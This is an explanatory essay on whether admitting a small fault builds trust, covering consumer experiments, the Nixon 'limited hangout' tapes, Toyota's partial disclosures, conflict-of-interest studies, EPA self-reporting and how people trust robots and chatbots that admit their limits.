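The first three experiments contain six comparisons between a flawed and a flawless product. Ein-Gar and colleagues report all six as statistically reliable, but each is very close to the borderline. The comparison for students who were not about to sit an exam narrowly misses it on the standard two-sided test (t = 1.92, p ≈ .056). If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, each comparison would have had about an even chance of succeeding, and all six would have succeeded about 3 times in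 100. Runs of narrow successes like this often appear when researchers leave out tests that didn't work or try several ways of analysing the data. They can also happen by luck, and we can't tell from the figures which happened here.

A replication by other researchers would help settle the matter, but FORRT's page for the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published these experiments, lists none. The page lists replication attempts for 38 other studies from the journal, of which 24 have a failed replication, 7 have mixed results and 7 have a success. Researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt, so the failure rate for the whole journal could be lower.

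One of the 24 is closely related. In 2010 Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala, who also worked on the chocolate study, reported that experts became more persuasive when they admitted uncertainty. The only attempt to replicate that study failed.

Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart found in *Positively useless* that shoppers liked a product more when its good reviews appeared alongside an irrelevant one-star review. An equally irrelevant five-star review didn't help. They attribute this to shoppers feeling more confident that they have the full picture when they see a negative review. The finding suggests that people can feel better informed without having learned anything useful. It offers some indirect support for the appeal of admitted flaws, though the criticism came from a customer rather than the seller and so wasn't an admission.

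The preoccupied students resemble the distracted mock jurors, the only ones who became more lenient when the defence revealed the defendant's record. In both cases, a volunteered fault worked on people who weren't thinking carefully and failed with people who were. The jurors seemed to rely on an impression of honesty, whereas Ein-Gar and colleagues think that buyers went back to the product's good points. The researchers never asked the students whether the chocolate seller seemed honest.

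### How much the choice of message matters

O'Keefe and Hoeken's review covers 30 choices a persuader can make, drawing on 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The average effects ranged from −.002 to .287, and the choice between one-sided and two-sided messages had the smallest. They compare a typical effect of .10 to a 3-point difference on an IQ scale.

The average effect of two-sided messages is almost certainly close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −.035 to .030. The 95% prediction interval for a new study is much wider, from −.28 to .27, so a particular two-sided message could help or hurt a good deal. At the favourable end of the prediction interval, about 64 per cent of people who received the two-sided message would be above the midpoint, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not. At the unfavourable end, those figures are reversed.

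Two-sided messages are typical in this respect. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects, so the option that usually works better could do worse next time.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying the conditions, as Ein-Gar and colleagues did with attention and order, rarely made the results dependable. They examined conditions that had at least ten studies. Picking the most favourable condition for each choice typically raised the average effect by only .06, and picking the best combination of two conditions raised it by .07. The prediction interval still included both helpful and harmful effects in 90 of 93 cases with one condition and in 211 of 214 with two. O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet, since most reviews record only obvious ones such as the topic or the type of audience.

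Small samples make small effects hard to detect. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of .10, but the median study in the review had 161. A study of that size would detect such an effect only about one time in four, and would usually overestimate it when it did, because only an unusually large result could be distinguished from chance. The champagne-glass experiment had 83 participants and reported much larger effects, which is another reason to wait for a replication. O'Keefe and Hoeken add that their own averages may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish studies that found little.

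Small effects can still matter when a message reaches many people, and O'Keefe and Hoeken give close elections as an example. But a message that backfires will also put off more people. An advertiser who shows ten million people the same admission has still tried only one message, and would do better to test it first than to rely on the average effect.

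## What is a limited hangout, and how does it work?

In a limited hangout, someone admits a lesser fault while hiding a worse one. Most of the experiments on companies and politicians differ in that there is only one fault to confess. The phrase "limited hangout" became famous because a White House recording system captured President Richard Nixon and his advisers planning one.

### The White House meeting of 22 March 1973

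In June 1972, burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. By March 1973, the burglars had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, and a Senate committee under Sam Ervin was preparing hearings. Nixon was resisting public testimony by his staff, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential.

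The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Among the President* and four advisers covers the afternoon of 22 March. The advisers were chief of staff H. R. Haldeman, domestic policy adviser John Ehrlichman, White House lawyer John Dean and John Mitchell, who had run the campaign. Haldeman warned that Nixon's use of executive privilege made him look guilty, because people watching the news would wonder why he didn't let his staff talk. Mitchell expected the facts to come out whatever they did. Nixon thought leaks would do far more harm than "letting it out there". Trial lawyers give much the same reasons for disclosing a client's weakness first.

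Dean was to write a report that Nixon could present to Ervin's committee as everything he knew. In return, they hoped, the committee would call fewer witnesses and question them in private. Dean had already written a part about Donald Segretti, who had played dirty tricks on Democratic candidates, and saw no major problem with it. He had not yet written the part about the burglary, which would list White House staff members and clear them. Ehrlichman summed up its message as "Nobody was involved".

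The report would have made some concessions. The Nixon Presidential Library's transcript of a meeting the evening before shows Nixon accepting that Dean would have to admit something about Segretti's dealings with Dwight Chapin, a former White House aide. In another of the library's recordings, Dean suggested admitting that White House staff had known about an intelligence operation, but not that it would involve crime. He thought this would be politically embarrassing, which was much better than criminal.

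Nixon and his advisers knew of worse facts. In a note he dictated about 21 March, which the Watergate Special Prosecution Force later transcribed, Nixon recalled that Dean had described "a cancerous growth around the President" and feared that he himself might be criminally liable. That evening they discussed how to respond to a demand from Howard Hunt, one of the Watergate conspirators, and whether Hunt could expect a pardon. Time's *WATERGATE* cites grand jury testimony that Hunt's lawyer received $75,000 the same day.

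Ehrlichman proposed that the report make "some passing reference to money". He wanted a credible document with the effect of "trimming the scope" of the Senate hearings. Nixon told Dean to keep the report very general, because specific details might end up proving everything.

Near the end of the meeting on 22 March, Nixon asked whether they now wanted to "let it hang out, so to speak". The slang phrase "let it all hang out" means to be completely open, and Nixon had used it in his note about Dean's confession. Dean replied that the plan didn't really amount to that. Haldeman called it "a limited hang out", Dean repeated the phrase, and Ehrlichman changed it to "a modified limited hang out".

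The report would also have given Nixon an excuse if more came out later. Ehrlichman imagined him saying that he had relied on Dean's report, was surprised by the new facts, and was "going to fire A, B, C, and D". Nixon preferred disclosure mainly because he expected the story to come out anyway, and he did not object to secrecy in principle. Later in the meeting he told Mitchell, "I want you all to stonewall it", if that would save the plan.

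The plan collapsed almost at once. On 23 March, Judge John Sirica read out a letter from James McCord, one of the burglars, saying that witnesses had lied at the trial and other people were involved. By 27 March, as Time reported, Nixon's circle was discussing what to do if another witness changed his story. Dean never delivered the report and soon began talking to prosecutors. Nixon resigned in August 1974, a month after the House Judiciary Committee published transcripts of eight of his conversations, including this one.

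The recordings are unusually good evidence of what the planners knew and intended. But the committee never received the report, so the case can't show whether a limited hangout works.

### Marchetti's definition

The usual definition comes from Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had been an assistant to the agency's director. Marchetti (1978), in *CIA to Admit Hunt Involvement in Kennedy Slaying*, described a limited hangout as "spy jargon" for what intelligence officers do when a secret is coming out and their cover story no longer works. They admit or even volunteer some of the truth while holding back the most damaging facts. He added that the public is usually too intrigued by the new information to look further.

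Marchetti may be right that the term began among spies, but the 1973 transcript doesn't show it. Haldeman seems to have been playing on Nixon's words, and none of the men in the room was an intelligence officer. Marchetti wrote his article four years after the transcripts became public. In it, he predicts that some of the conspirators will "twist slowly in the wind", which is close to another well-known remark Ehrlichman made in 1973.

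The article appeared in *The Spotlight*, a weekly paper published by the far-right group Liberty Lobby. A committee of the House of Representatives was then investigating the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. Marchetti claimed that CIA officials had met that March and decided to sacrifice Hunt, who had once worked for the agency, by "admitting" at the committee's hearings that he had been part of the conspiracy. Marchetti also described a 1966 CIA memo about the need to explain Hunt's presence in Dallas on the day of the murder.

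Hunt sued Liberty Lobby for libel, and a jury awarded him $650,000. The appeal court agreed that Hunt had produced enough evidence of "actual malice", which means publishing something while knowing it is false or seriously doubting it. But it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had also let jurors find for Hunt if the paper had merely fallen far below the standards of responsible publishers (Henderson, 1983, *Hunt v. Liberty Lobby*).

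The second jury found for Liberty Lobby. One juror said the panel had seen no evidence of malice, according to the Associated Press' *Jury says Hunt not libeled in article about JFK plot* (1985). Hunt appealed and lost, in an opinion by Judge Kravitch. A jury that finds no malice has not decided that the story was true, though people sometimes treat the second verdict as proof that Hunt was involved in the assassination. At the first trial, Liberty Lobby had even conceded that Hunt was not in Dallas that day.

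The admission Marchetti predicted never came. The House committee reported that the rumour about the memo "was not founded on fact" and that it had found nothing to contradict Hunt's denial. Three CIA officials swore that they had searched the files and found no such memo. Someone who distrusts the CIA may not believe them, but their testimony helped Hunt, whereas Marchetti had predicted that the agency would incriminate him.

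The article still has admirers. In *The Importance of Victor Marchetti, Forgotten JFK Whistleblower*, Morley (2025) credits Marchetti with predicting the CIA's strategy. A copy circulates as a supposed CIA document, but the website On the Trail of Delusion points out that it is only the *Spotlight* article with a stamp from Hunt's lawsuit.

### How it is supposed to work

Marchetti's definition and the White House plan suggest four steps:

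1. Secrecy begins to fail.
2. The people with the secret release a true but less damaging fact.
3. The public pays attention to that fact and gives them credit for releasing it.
4. Inquiry into the rest slows down.

Internal records can show that the first two steps happened in a particular case. Some experiments have also studied partial confession, but in ordinary people rather than officials with an organisation to protect.

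The idea that an admission earns credit has the most experimental support. Participants in the politician and doctor studies trusted a wrongdoer somewhat more if he confessed, and more still if he explained why. An audience that doesn't know about the worse fact is in the same position as those participants. But vague confessions gained little in other experiments, so the very general report that Nixon wanted might not have earned much credit.

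There is little evidence that the released fact also draws attention away from the rest. Experiments on stealing thunder typically end with a questionnaire or a verdict, so they can't show whether journalists or investigators would have stopped looking. The claim rests on anecdotes, some of which suggest the opposite. On 22 March, Dean warned that reporters would go through a published report day after day and could question the White House for a full day about each item. Dan Hardway, a fierce critic of the CIA who had worked for the House committee on the Kennedy assassination, says in *Thank You, Phil Shenon* (2015) that limited hangouts normally point to new lines of investigation.

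A simple model shows why slowing the inquiry matters so much. Suppose a speaker has decided to admit something and is choosing between all of it and part of it. Write F for the speaker's standing after a full admission, L after a limited one if the rest stays hidden, and X if the rest comes out later. If q is the chance that it comes out, the limited admission gives the better expected result when:

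(1 − q) × L + q × X > F

which is the same as:

q < (L − F) / (L − X)

Suppose, with invented scores, that a speaker gets 60 for a limited admission that holds, 40 for a full admission and 20 for a limited admission that is later exposed. The limited admission is then better only if the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. That chance falls if the admission satisfies investigators. It rises if the admission gives them new leads, and above 50 per cent the speaker would have done better to admit everything. Ehrlichman's idea that Nixon could claim to have relied on Dean's report would have raised the score for being exposed. If it had raised that score to 30, the threshold would have been 67 per cent. The model leaves out anyone the hidden fact might hurt.

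### When is the label justified?

The main objection to the idea is that almost any disclosure can be called a limited hangout. Early statements are often incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as facts that aren't yet known, laws that require secrecy, or a lawyer's advice to say little. If more comes out later, a suspicious observer can say that the first statement was designed to hide it, and if nothing more comes out, that the hangout worked.

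The accusation can also hurt honest officials. An official who discloses everything known so far could lose credit for it, as the driver in the mock trial did when the prosecutor called his confession a tactic.

Legitimate reasons for silence can also serve as excuses. On 22 March, Nixon suggested that Dean's report could leave some matters out to avoid compromising the rights of the Watergate defendants, some of whom were appealing their convictions. That was a real legal concern, and Mitchell and Dean had both raised the trial as a problem. But a reader of the report could not have known whether Dean had left something out to protect the defendants or to protect Nixon.

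To justify the label, an accuser should be able to show that:

- the speaker admitted something true and damaging;
- whoever decided what to admit already knew a specific worse fact, preferably from records made at the time;
- legal duties and unfinished inquiries don't explain why they left it out;
- they meant the admission to help keep the worse fact hidden.

Purpose is the hardest part to prove, and usually requires a recording, an internal message or testimony from someone involved. Without that proof, a disclosure may still be a partial and harmful admission. The White House plan had the purpose but never led to a disclosure. Marchetti called the CIA's dealings with the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, a "classic example" of a limited hangout, but his article cited no document to support this.

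### Toyota's floor mats and sticky pedals

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four members of a family. A loose floor mat had trapped the accelerator. Toyota, which owns the Lexus brand, came under pressure from the press and from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator.

Toyota already knew about a separate fault, a plastic in some of its accelerator pedals that could make them stick when partly pressed. Customers in Europe had reported the problem in 2008 and early 2009, and Toyota had begun to change the design there. Much of what is known about its decisions comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2014), which Toyota formally accepted as true in an agreement with the department.

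By September 2009, a manager had told Toyota executives that sticking pedals affected the Camry, Corolla, Matrix and Avalon in North America. Another employee had listed 39 possible cases from warranty records. Around 17 September, Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car. Less than two weeks later, it agreed to recall eight models over their floor mats, without telling NHTSA about the pedals.

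In October, Toyota cancelled a planned change to the American pedals so that NHTSA wouldn't learn of the fault. Managers gave the order orally and told staff not to write it down. Toyota was also hiding the extent of the mat problem. Its tests showed that the Corolla, which was not among the eight models, had no clearance between a fully pressed pedal and the floor. An internal document described any clearance up to 10 millimetres as high risk.

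The best evidence of a limited hangout concerns a smaller disclosure in November. Around the 12th, the leaders of Toyota's quality group in Japan decided what they could tell NHTSA about the pedals. If they disclosed anything, they would mention only some reports of unexpected acceleration that did not seem to involve floor mats, and say that Toyota had reached no findings and had only just begun to investigate. They would not hand over the list of warranty cases.

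On 17 November, Toyota told NHTSA about three Corollas and several other vehicles, but left out the cause, the European history and the cancelled design change. The same day, a member of the quality group wrote to one of its leaders that "we can no longer separate this problem" from the mats. The writer added that it was a delicate question how far Toyota could emphasise the mats when its leaders met NHTSA. In December, the company was still assuring the public that it had dealt with the root cause.

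This disclosure passes all four tests. The reports were real and damaging, and the people who chose what to disclose knew the cause. An unfinished inquiry doesn't excuse them, because they planned to misstate how far the investigation had gone. Neither does a duty of secrecy, because the law required Toyota to report safety defects. The case also shows that a limited hangout may need outright lies, since Toyota couldn't present the mats as the whole problem just by keeping quiet about the pedals.

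Toyota's attempt to limit inquiry had mixed success. NHTSA had said it would open an investigation if Toyota refused the September mat recall, so agreeing to it gave Toyota some protection. But reporters kept finding cases that mats could not explain, and one news outlet was preparing a feature about a car whose pedal had apparently stuck. On 16 January 2010, less than four months after agreeing to the recall, Toyota told NHTSA about the pedal changes in America and Europe. It then gave regulators and Congress a false account of when it had discovered the fault, which made its response look faster than it had been.

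Toyota made a similar choice in 2007, when it recalled 55,000 floor mats without sharing test results that pointed to problems in the cars themselves. A Toyota employee boasted in an internal email that this had avoided more than $100 million in unnecessary costs. In 2014 a judge accepted a deal under which Toyota paid $1.2 billion to avoid prosecution over its conduct in 2009 and 2010, according to the Associated Press (2014).

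### The CIA and the Warren Commission

The best-documented intelligence case fits the definition less closely. President Lyndon Johnson set up the Warren Commission to investigate Kennedy's murder, and in 1964 it concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone. In 2013 the CIA's historian, David Robarge, wrote a secret study of how John McCone, the agency's director during the investigation, had dealt with the commission. The CIA declassified the study in 2014. UPI (2015) reported that Robarge described a "benign cover up" in which McCone kept "incendiary" information from the commission.

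The most important omission was the CIA's plots to kill the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, because they gave Cuba a possible motive for revenge. The journalist Philip Shenon also blamed Richard Helms, another senior official, for not telling the commission about the plots, according to the CIA's review of Shenon's book. According to Fox News' *Declassified CIA report concluded director led cover up of Kennedy assassination investigation*, Robarge found that McCone was sure that Oswald had acted alone. McCone had told the agency to give only "passive, reactive and selective" help.

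Robarge's study is strong evidence that senior officials deliberately withheld important facts from the commission while giving it other information. But it doesn't identify a smaller fault that McCone admitted to protect the larger secret. Selective help can mislead investigators without a confession, so this case is only a loose example of a limited hangout.

Documents released in 2025 reveal another concealment, which was a flat denial rather than a partial admission. The CIA had told both the Warren Commission and the later House committee that an officer known as "Howard" did not exist. Dawn's *CIA had 'ties with Oswald' before JFK assassination* reported that Howard was George Joannides, who had managed and financed a Cuban student group in contact with Oswald before the murder.

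In 2015 Hardway called the CIA's acknowledgement of a "benign cover up" a new limited hangout. The admission didn't persuade him to stop asking questions, and Hardway (2025) cited it to Congress as part of a long history of obstruction. The Joannides documents give him some reason for suspicion, because they show that the CIA had still not disclosed everything in 2014. But Robarge's study was classified when he wrote it, so he probably didn't intend it to distract the public. To support Hardway's label, there would need to be evidence that the officials who later decided to release the study knew of something worse and hoped to draw attention away from it.

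## Is someone who admits a small fault more honest about the rest?

Many of the experiments on confession found that an admission raises trust. Whether the speaker deserves that trust depends on how often people with nothing serious to hide volunteer a small fault, and how often people who are hiding something serious do the same. The experiments don't measure either rate.

### What a listener should conclude

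Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the two numbers. Suppose that 100 of 200 speakers are hiding a serious fault (concealers) and the other 100 are not (open speakers), and that 90 of the open speakers volunteer a small fault. If only 20 of the concealers do so too, 90 of the 110 people who admit a small fault are open, so an admission should raise a listener's estimate that the speaker is open from 50 to about 82 per cent. If 80 of the concealers do so, the estimate should rise only to about 53 per cent (90 out of 170).

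In general:

odds after the admission = odds before × (open speakers' rate / concealers' rate)

The ratio in brackets is 4.5 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. Silence carries information too:

| Concealers who admit a small fault | Chance the speaker is open, after an admission | Chance the speaker is open, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
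| 95% | 49% | 67% |

The last row is possible because speakers who are hiding something may need the extra trust more than open speakers do. An admission would then be slight evidence against the speaker's honesty.

These rates can also change. A car seller who learns that pointing out scratches helps to sell cars with failing gearboxes will point out more scratches. So the more audiences reward small admissions, the less they can infer from them. The mock jurors who stopped rewarding the drink-driver's admission once the prosecutor called it a tactic may have been reasoning correctly.

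Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who volunteer small faults conceal fewer large ones. Such a test would give people both a small and a serious fault, let them choose what to admit, and then check whether those who admitted the small one hid the serious one less often than the others did. The nearest evidence comes from studies of paid advisers, companies that broke environmental rules, and people who cheated in experiments.

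### Cheats who confess to a little

In *I cheated, but only a little* (2014), Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi studied people who confess to only part of what they did. Medical Xpress' *Telling the whole truth may ease feelings of guilt* (2014) describes their five experiments on 4,167 people. In the largest, 2,113 people predicted ten coin tosses online and earned 10 cents for every prediction they reported as correct. The participants didn't know that the researchers could see the real results.

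About 35 per cent of participants cheated, typically by claiming about three extra correct predictions. The researchers then let participants confess and promised them they would keep the money. Nineteen per cent of the cheats confessed, and four in ten of those admitted only some of their cheating. Partial confessions were more common among people who had cheated as much as they could.

These figures allow a rough check on what a confession was worth as evidence. Assuming that only cheats confessed, every 1,000 participants would divide into about:

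- 650 who did not cheat;
- 284 who cheated and said nothing;
- 40 who confessed to everything;
- 27 who confessed to part.

About 60 per cent of those who confessed had therefore told the whole truth, compared with about 70 per cent of those who confessed nothing. A listener who knew only whether a participant had confessed should have trusted a confessor slightly less than a silent participant, because most of the silent ones had nothing to confess. But if more than about 45 per cent of participants had cheated, and cheaters had confessed at the same rates, the confessors would have been the more truthful group. A listener who already knows that someone cheated should also welcome a confession, since silence would mean the person is still lying.

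Another of the experiments tested whether people believe a partial confession. Participants read about a man who had reported rolling a six in a game that paid more for higher numbers. In different versions, he later admitted to a one, admitted to a five or stuck to the six. Readers were most likely to believe him when he admitted to a one and least likely when he stuck to the six. This makes sense, because nobody would gain by pretending to have rolled a one. But because readers believed the five more than the six, a man who had rolled a one could gain some credibility by admitting to a five.

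Peer says partial confession attracts people because they expect others to believe it, and expect it to relieve more guilt than not confessing. The die-roll result suggests they are right about being believed, but they may be wrong about guilt. In a coin-toss experiment with 719 people, partial confessors reported more fear, shame and guilt than full confessors or cheats who kept quiet. Another 357 people described a real confession they had made, and those who had held something back felt more guilt and regret. However, participants chose how much to confess, so those who confessed in part may already have felt worse.

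An admission is also evidence of the fault itself. Psychologists have long used impression-management scales, which ask about common minor failings, on the assumption that people who deny these failings are making themselves look better than they are. *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015) compared scores on one of these scales with behaviour in an anonymous task that rewarded cheating, and found that people who admitted more failings cheated more. *Self-reported ethical risk taking tendencies predict actual dishonesty* (Zimerman, Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer, 2014) found that people who described themselves as more willing to take unethical risks lied more about coin tosses.

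People answering a research questionnaire have little reason to impress anyone, so their answers don't show what a buyer can infer when a car seller admits a fault. But the answers are evidence against assuming that people who admit small faults have fewer large ones.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Some admissions bear directly on whether to believe what the speaker says next, such as when a doctor tells a patient about her own payments from a drug's maker. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how such disclosures affect the advice that comes with them in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

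According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, the experiment had 147 students, each acting as an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more for more accurate guesses of its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this conflict.

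The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice rose by $4. Their average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. Individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

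Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel freer to mislead someone they have warned (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both mechanisms.

An experiment on house prices, with 261 people, produced the same pattern. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, compared with about $236,000 from advisers with a hidden conflict of interest and about $255,000 from those who had to write out a disclosure by hand.

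People also find it hard to ignore a number they have good reason to distrust. Cain and Don Moore gave 112 students factual questions with suggested answers that were 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions still shifted their answers, and the warnings made no reliable difference. But the study had eight versions with only about 14 students in each, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings.

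The coin and house experiments show that disclosing a conflict of interest can make a speaker less honest afterwards, a possibility the Bayes calculation leaves out. They can't show what sort of person chooses to disclose a conflict, because the experimenters decided who did.

### When advisers have a choice

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first repeated the finding with a different task. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. The 97 advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average when the other person learned of this conflict of interest, and 29 too high when it stayed hidden. Those who learned of it trusted the advice less, yet their guesses were 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for the others.

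In a second experiment, advisers could refuse the payment scheme that created the conflict of interest. When the conflict would stay secret, 63 per cent accepted the scheme, but only 33 per cent did when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure reduced the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 because it discouraged advisers from taking on the conflict. Those who accepted the scheme still gave inflated advice.

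The third experiment came close to testing this directly. In it, 85 advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest and whether to disclose their choice. All 65 who refused the conflict said so, and their advice was accurate. Of the 20 who accepted it, the 11 who disclosed it gave advice that was 118 dots too high on average, compared with 159 for the 9 who hid it.

With groups this small, the 41-dot difference has a margin of error of about 90 dots, so it doesn't show whether the advisers who disclosed were more honest. Their advice was still far from honest, since the grid had only 455 filled dots. Seven of the 11 who disclosed had given ethical reasons for doing so, such as the other person's right to know.

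Other experiments found that disclosure reduces bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. In another, by Church and Kuang, listeners could punish advisers for bad advice. Sah's experiments suggest that disclosure reduces bias in medicine, where professional norms put the client first.

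Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so listeners who later saw the range could tell that an adviser had lied. Real doctors often believe their own biased advice, and patients rarely find out what the right advice would have been. Cain is defending earlier findings, but the argument explains the conflicting results fairly well. Disclosure seems to help more when listeners can check the advice and act on what they find.

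In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Companies that report themselves

The best field evidence on small admissions comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but it still has to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule.

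Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies had reported under the EPA's self-reporting policy with those the EPA had found itself. Failures to report information or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations, but only 17 per cent of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any reduction for self-reporting, was $5,674 for self-reported violations and $17,800 for those in the EPA's administrative cases. The telephone company GTE reported 600 violations, of which 511 concerned its failure to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that the authorities had caught, and also found that companies tended to use it for violations of reporting rules.

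Some companies may have confessed to paperwork offences to distract the EPA from their emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico discuss this possibility but couldn't confirm it, and the way the fines worked could produce the same pattern without any such plan. If F is the full fine, x the share that the EPA waives for self-reporting and p the chance that it would otherwise find the violation, a company saves money by reporting when:

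(1 − x) × F < p × F

which is the same as:

p > 1 − x

A company gains little by failing to file a form, so nearly all of the fine is punitive. The punitive part was about 98 per cent of GTE's fine, which made reporting worthwhile if the chance of discovery was above about 2 per cent. If only a third of a fine were punitive, the chance of discovery would have to be above 67 per cent. The policy also excluded violations that had caused, or might cause, serious harm. A company following these incentives could therefore confess mostly to small violations, and the EPA would learn little about the company's emissions from those confessions.

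Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted attention away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the results justified this.

In an earlier working paper, Toffel and Short found that facilities with clean records had fewer accidental toxic releases after committing to police themselves, but they found no sign of this among facilities with worse records. A self-report was therefore least informative about the companies that most needed watching. Both versions of the study looked at what companies did later, so they can't show what those companies were hiding when they confessed.

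### What makes an admission informative

The Bayes calculation suggests that an admission is good evidence of openness if people who are hiding something would be much less willing to make it than people who are being open. Four features of an admission make such a difference more likely, though no experiment has measured how much each one adds.

An admission is informative about a speaker's honesty if it puts the speaker at a disadvantage, and a greater one if they are hiding something. Honest and dishonest car sellers lose about the same by pointing out a scratch. If they invite the buyer's mechanic to take the gearbox apart, an honest seller loses an hour or so, but a dishonest one may lose the sale.

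The admission is also specific enough to check, which makes it riskier for someone who is hiding something. But that is true only if checking the details could expose what is hidden. In November 2009, Toyota gave American regulators details of real cars but left out a fault it had already identified.

An admission is also better evidence of honesty if the fact was unlikely to come out otherwise, as when someone reports an overpayment that nobody had noticed. Trial lawyers, by contrast, mostly volunteer weaknesses that they expect the other side to use, and the Government warned in *Ohler* that jurors may give too much credit for this.

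Finally, the admission should concern the matter at stake. Admitting that Donald Segretti had played dirty tricks on Democratic candidates would have revealed little about who was behind the Watergate burglary. A conflict of interest is relevant to the advice that follows, but the coin-jar experiment shows that relevance isn't enough.

When a car seller admits a small fault, the buyer can ask whether he knows of anything else wrong with the car. A seller who is hiding a faulty gearbox must then lie outright or avoid the question, and a lie may be harder to excuse later than an omission.

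### Is a norm of admitting faults still worthwhile?

Defenders of small admissions can concede that each one proves little and still argue that a general habit of admitting faults is valuable, because other people can act on what they learn. Firefighters, for instance, would want to know which buildings contain batteries full of sulphuric acid, whatever GTE's motives for reporting them.

A norm of admitting small faults makes silence more informative. Suppose half of speakers are open and half are concealers, and the norm raises the share of open speakers who volunteer a small fault from 90 to 99 per cent, while the share of concealers who do so stays at 80 per cent. The chance that a speaker who admits a fault is open rises only from 53 to 55 per cent, but the chance that a silent speaker is open falls from 33 to about 5 per cent. If the norm also raises the concealers' rate to 95 per cent,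 a silent speaker has about a 17 per cent chance of being open, so silence is still more informative than it was before the norm.

Audiences do not always notice silence, though. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. These films earn more than films with bad reviews, apparently because some filmgoers don't ask why there are no reviews. In Sah and Loewenstein's own experiment, advisers knew that advisees would learn if an adviser chose not to disclose, which may be why so many advisers refused the conflict of interest. A norm of admitting faults probably needs something similar, such as a form that shows when someone has left a question blank.

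The main danger is that admissions replace stronger protections. Cain and Banker think this may be the most serious drawback of disclosure, because an institution that requires doctors to declare payments may make less effort to stop the payments. A regulator that rewards small confessions with fewer inspections takes a similar risk. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's findings that companies that promise to police themselves comply better under certain conditions, and that watching them works better than warning them.

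## Do people trust an AI system more when it admits limits or mistakes?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in huge amounts of writing. It can produce a falsehood as fluently as a fact, so its makers have reason to warn users. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends openings such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Such an opening might increase a user's trust, as the scratch increased the car buyer's, or it might lead the user to stop using the chatbot.

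Experiments with machines measure how much people like the machine, trust it and rely on it, and these don't always change together. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Reliance helps users only when the advice is right, so an admission that makes them follow a chatbot less can leave them better off if the answers they reject are mostly wrong.

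### Clumsy robots

According to the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), Nicole Mirnig reported that people liked a faulty robot significantly more than a flawless one, and took this as confirmation of the pratfall effect. *Understandable Robots* (2022) adds that the fault was unrelated to the robot's task, as the spilled coffee was in the pratfall experiment, and that people didn't think the robot was less intelligent because of it.

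People can like a robot without trusting it. *Understandable Robots* also cites work by Salem and colleagues in which people found a faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy than a faultless one. Even the gain in liking is uncertain. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), people built objects with a robot that kept malfunctioning, and they rated it slightly less likeable and less intelligent than when it worked properly. Some of these differences could have been due to chance, and the robot offered ways to recover from its faults, which may have kept its ratings from falling further.

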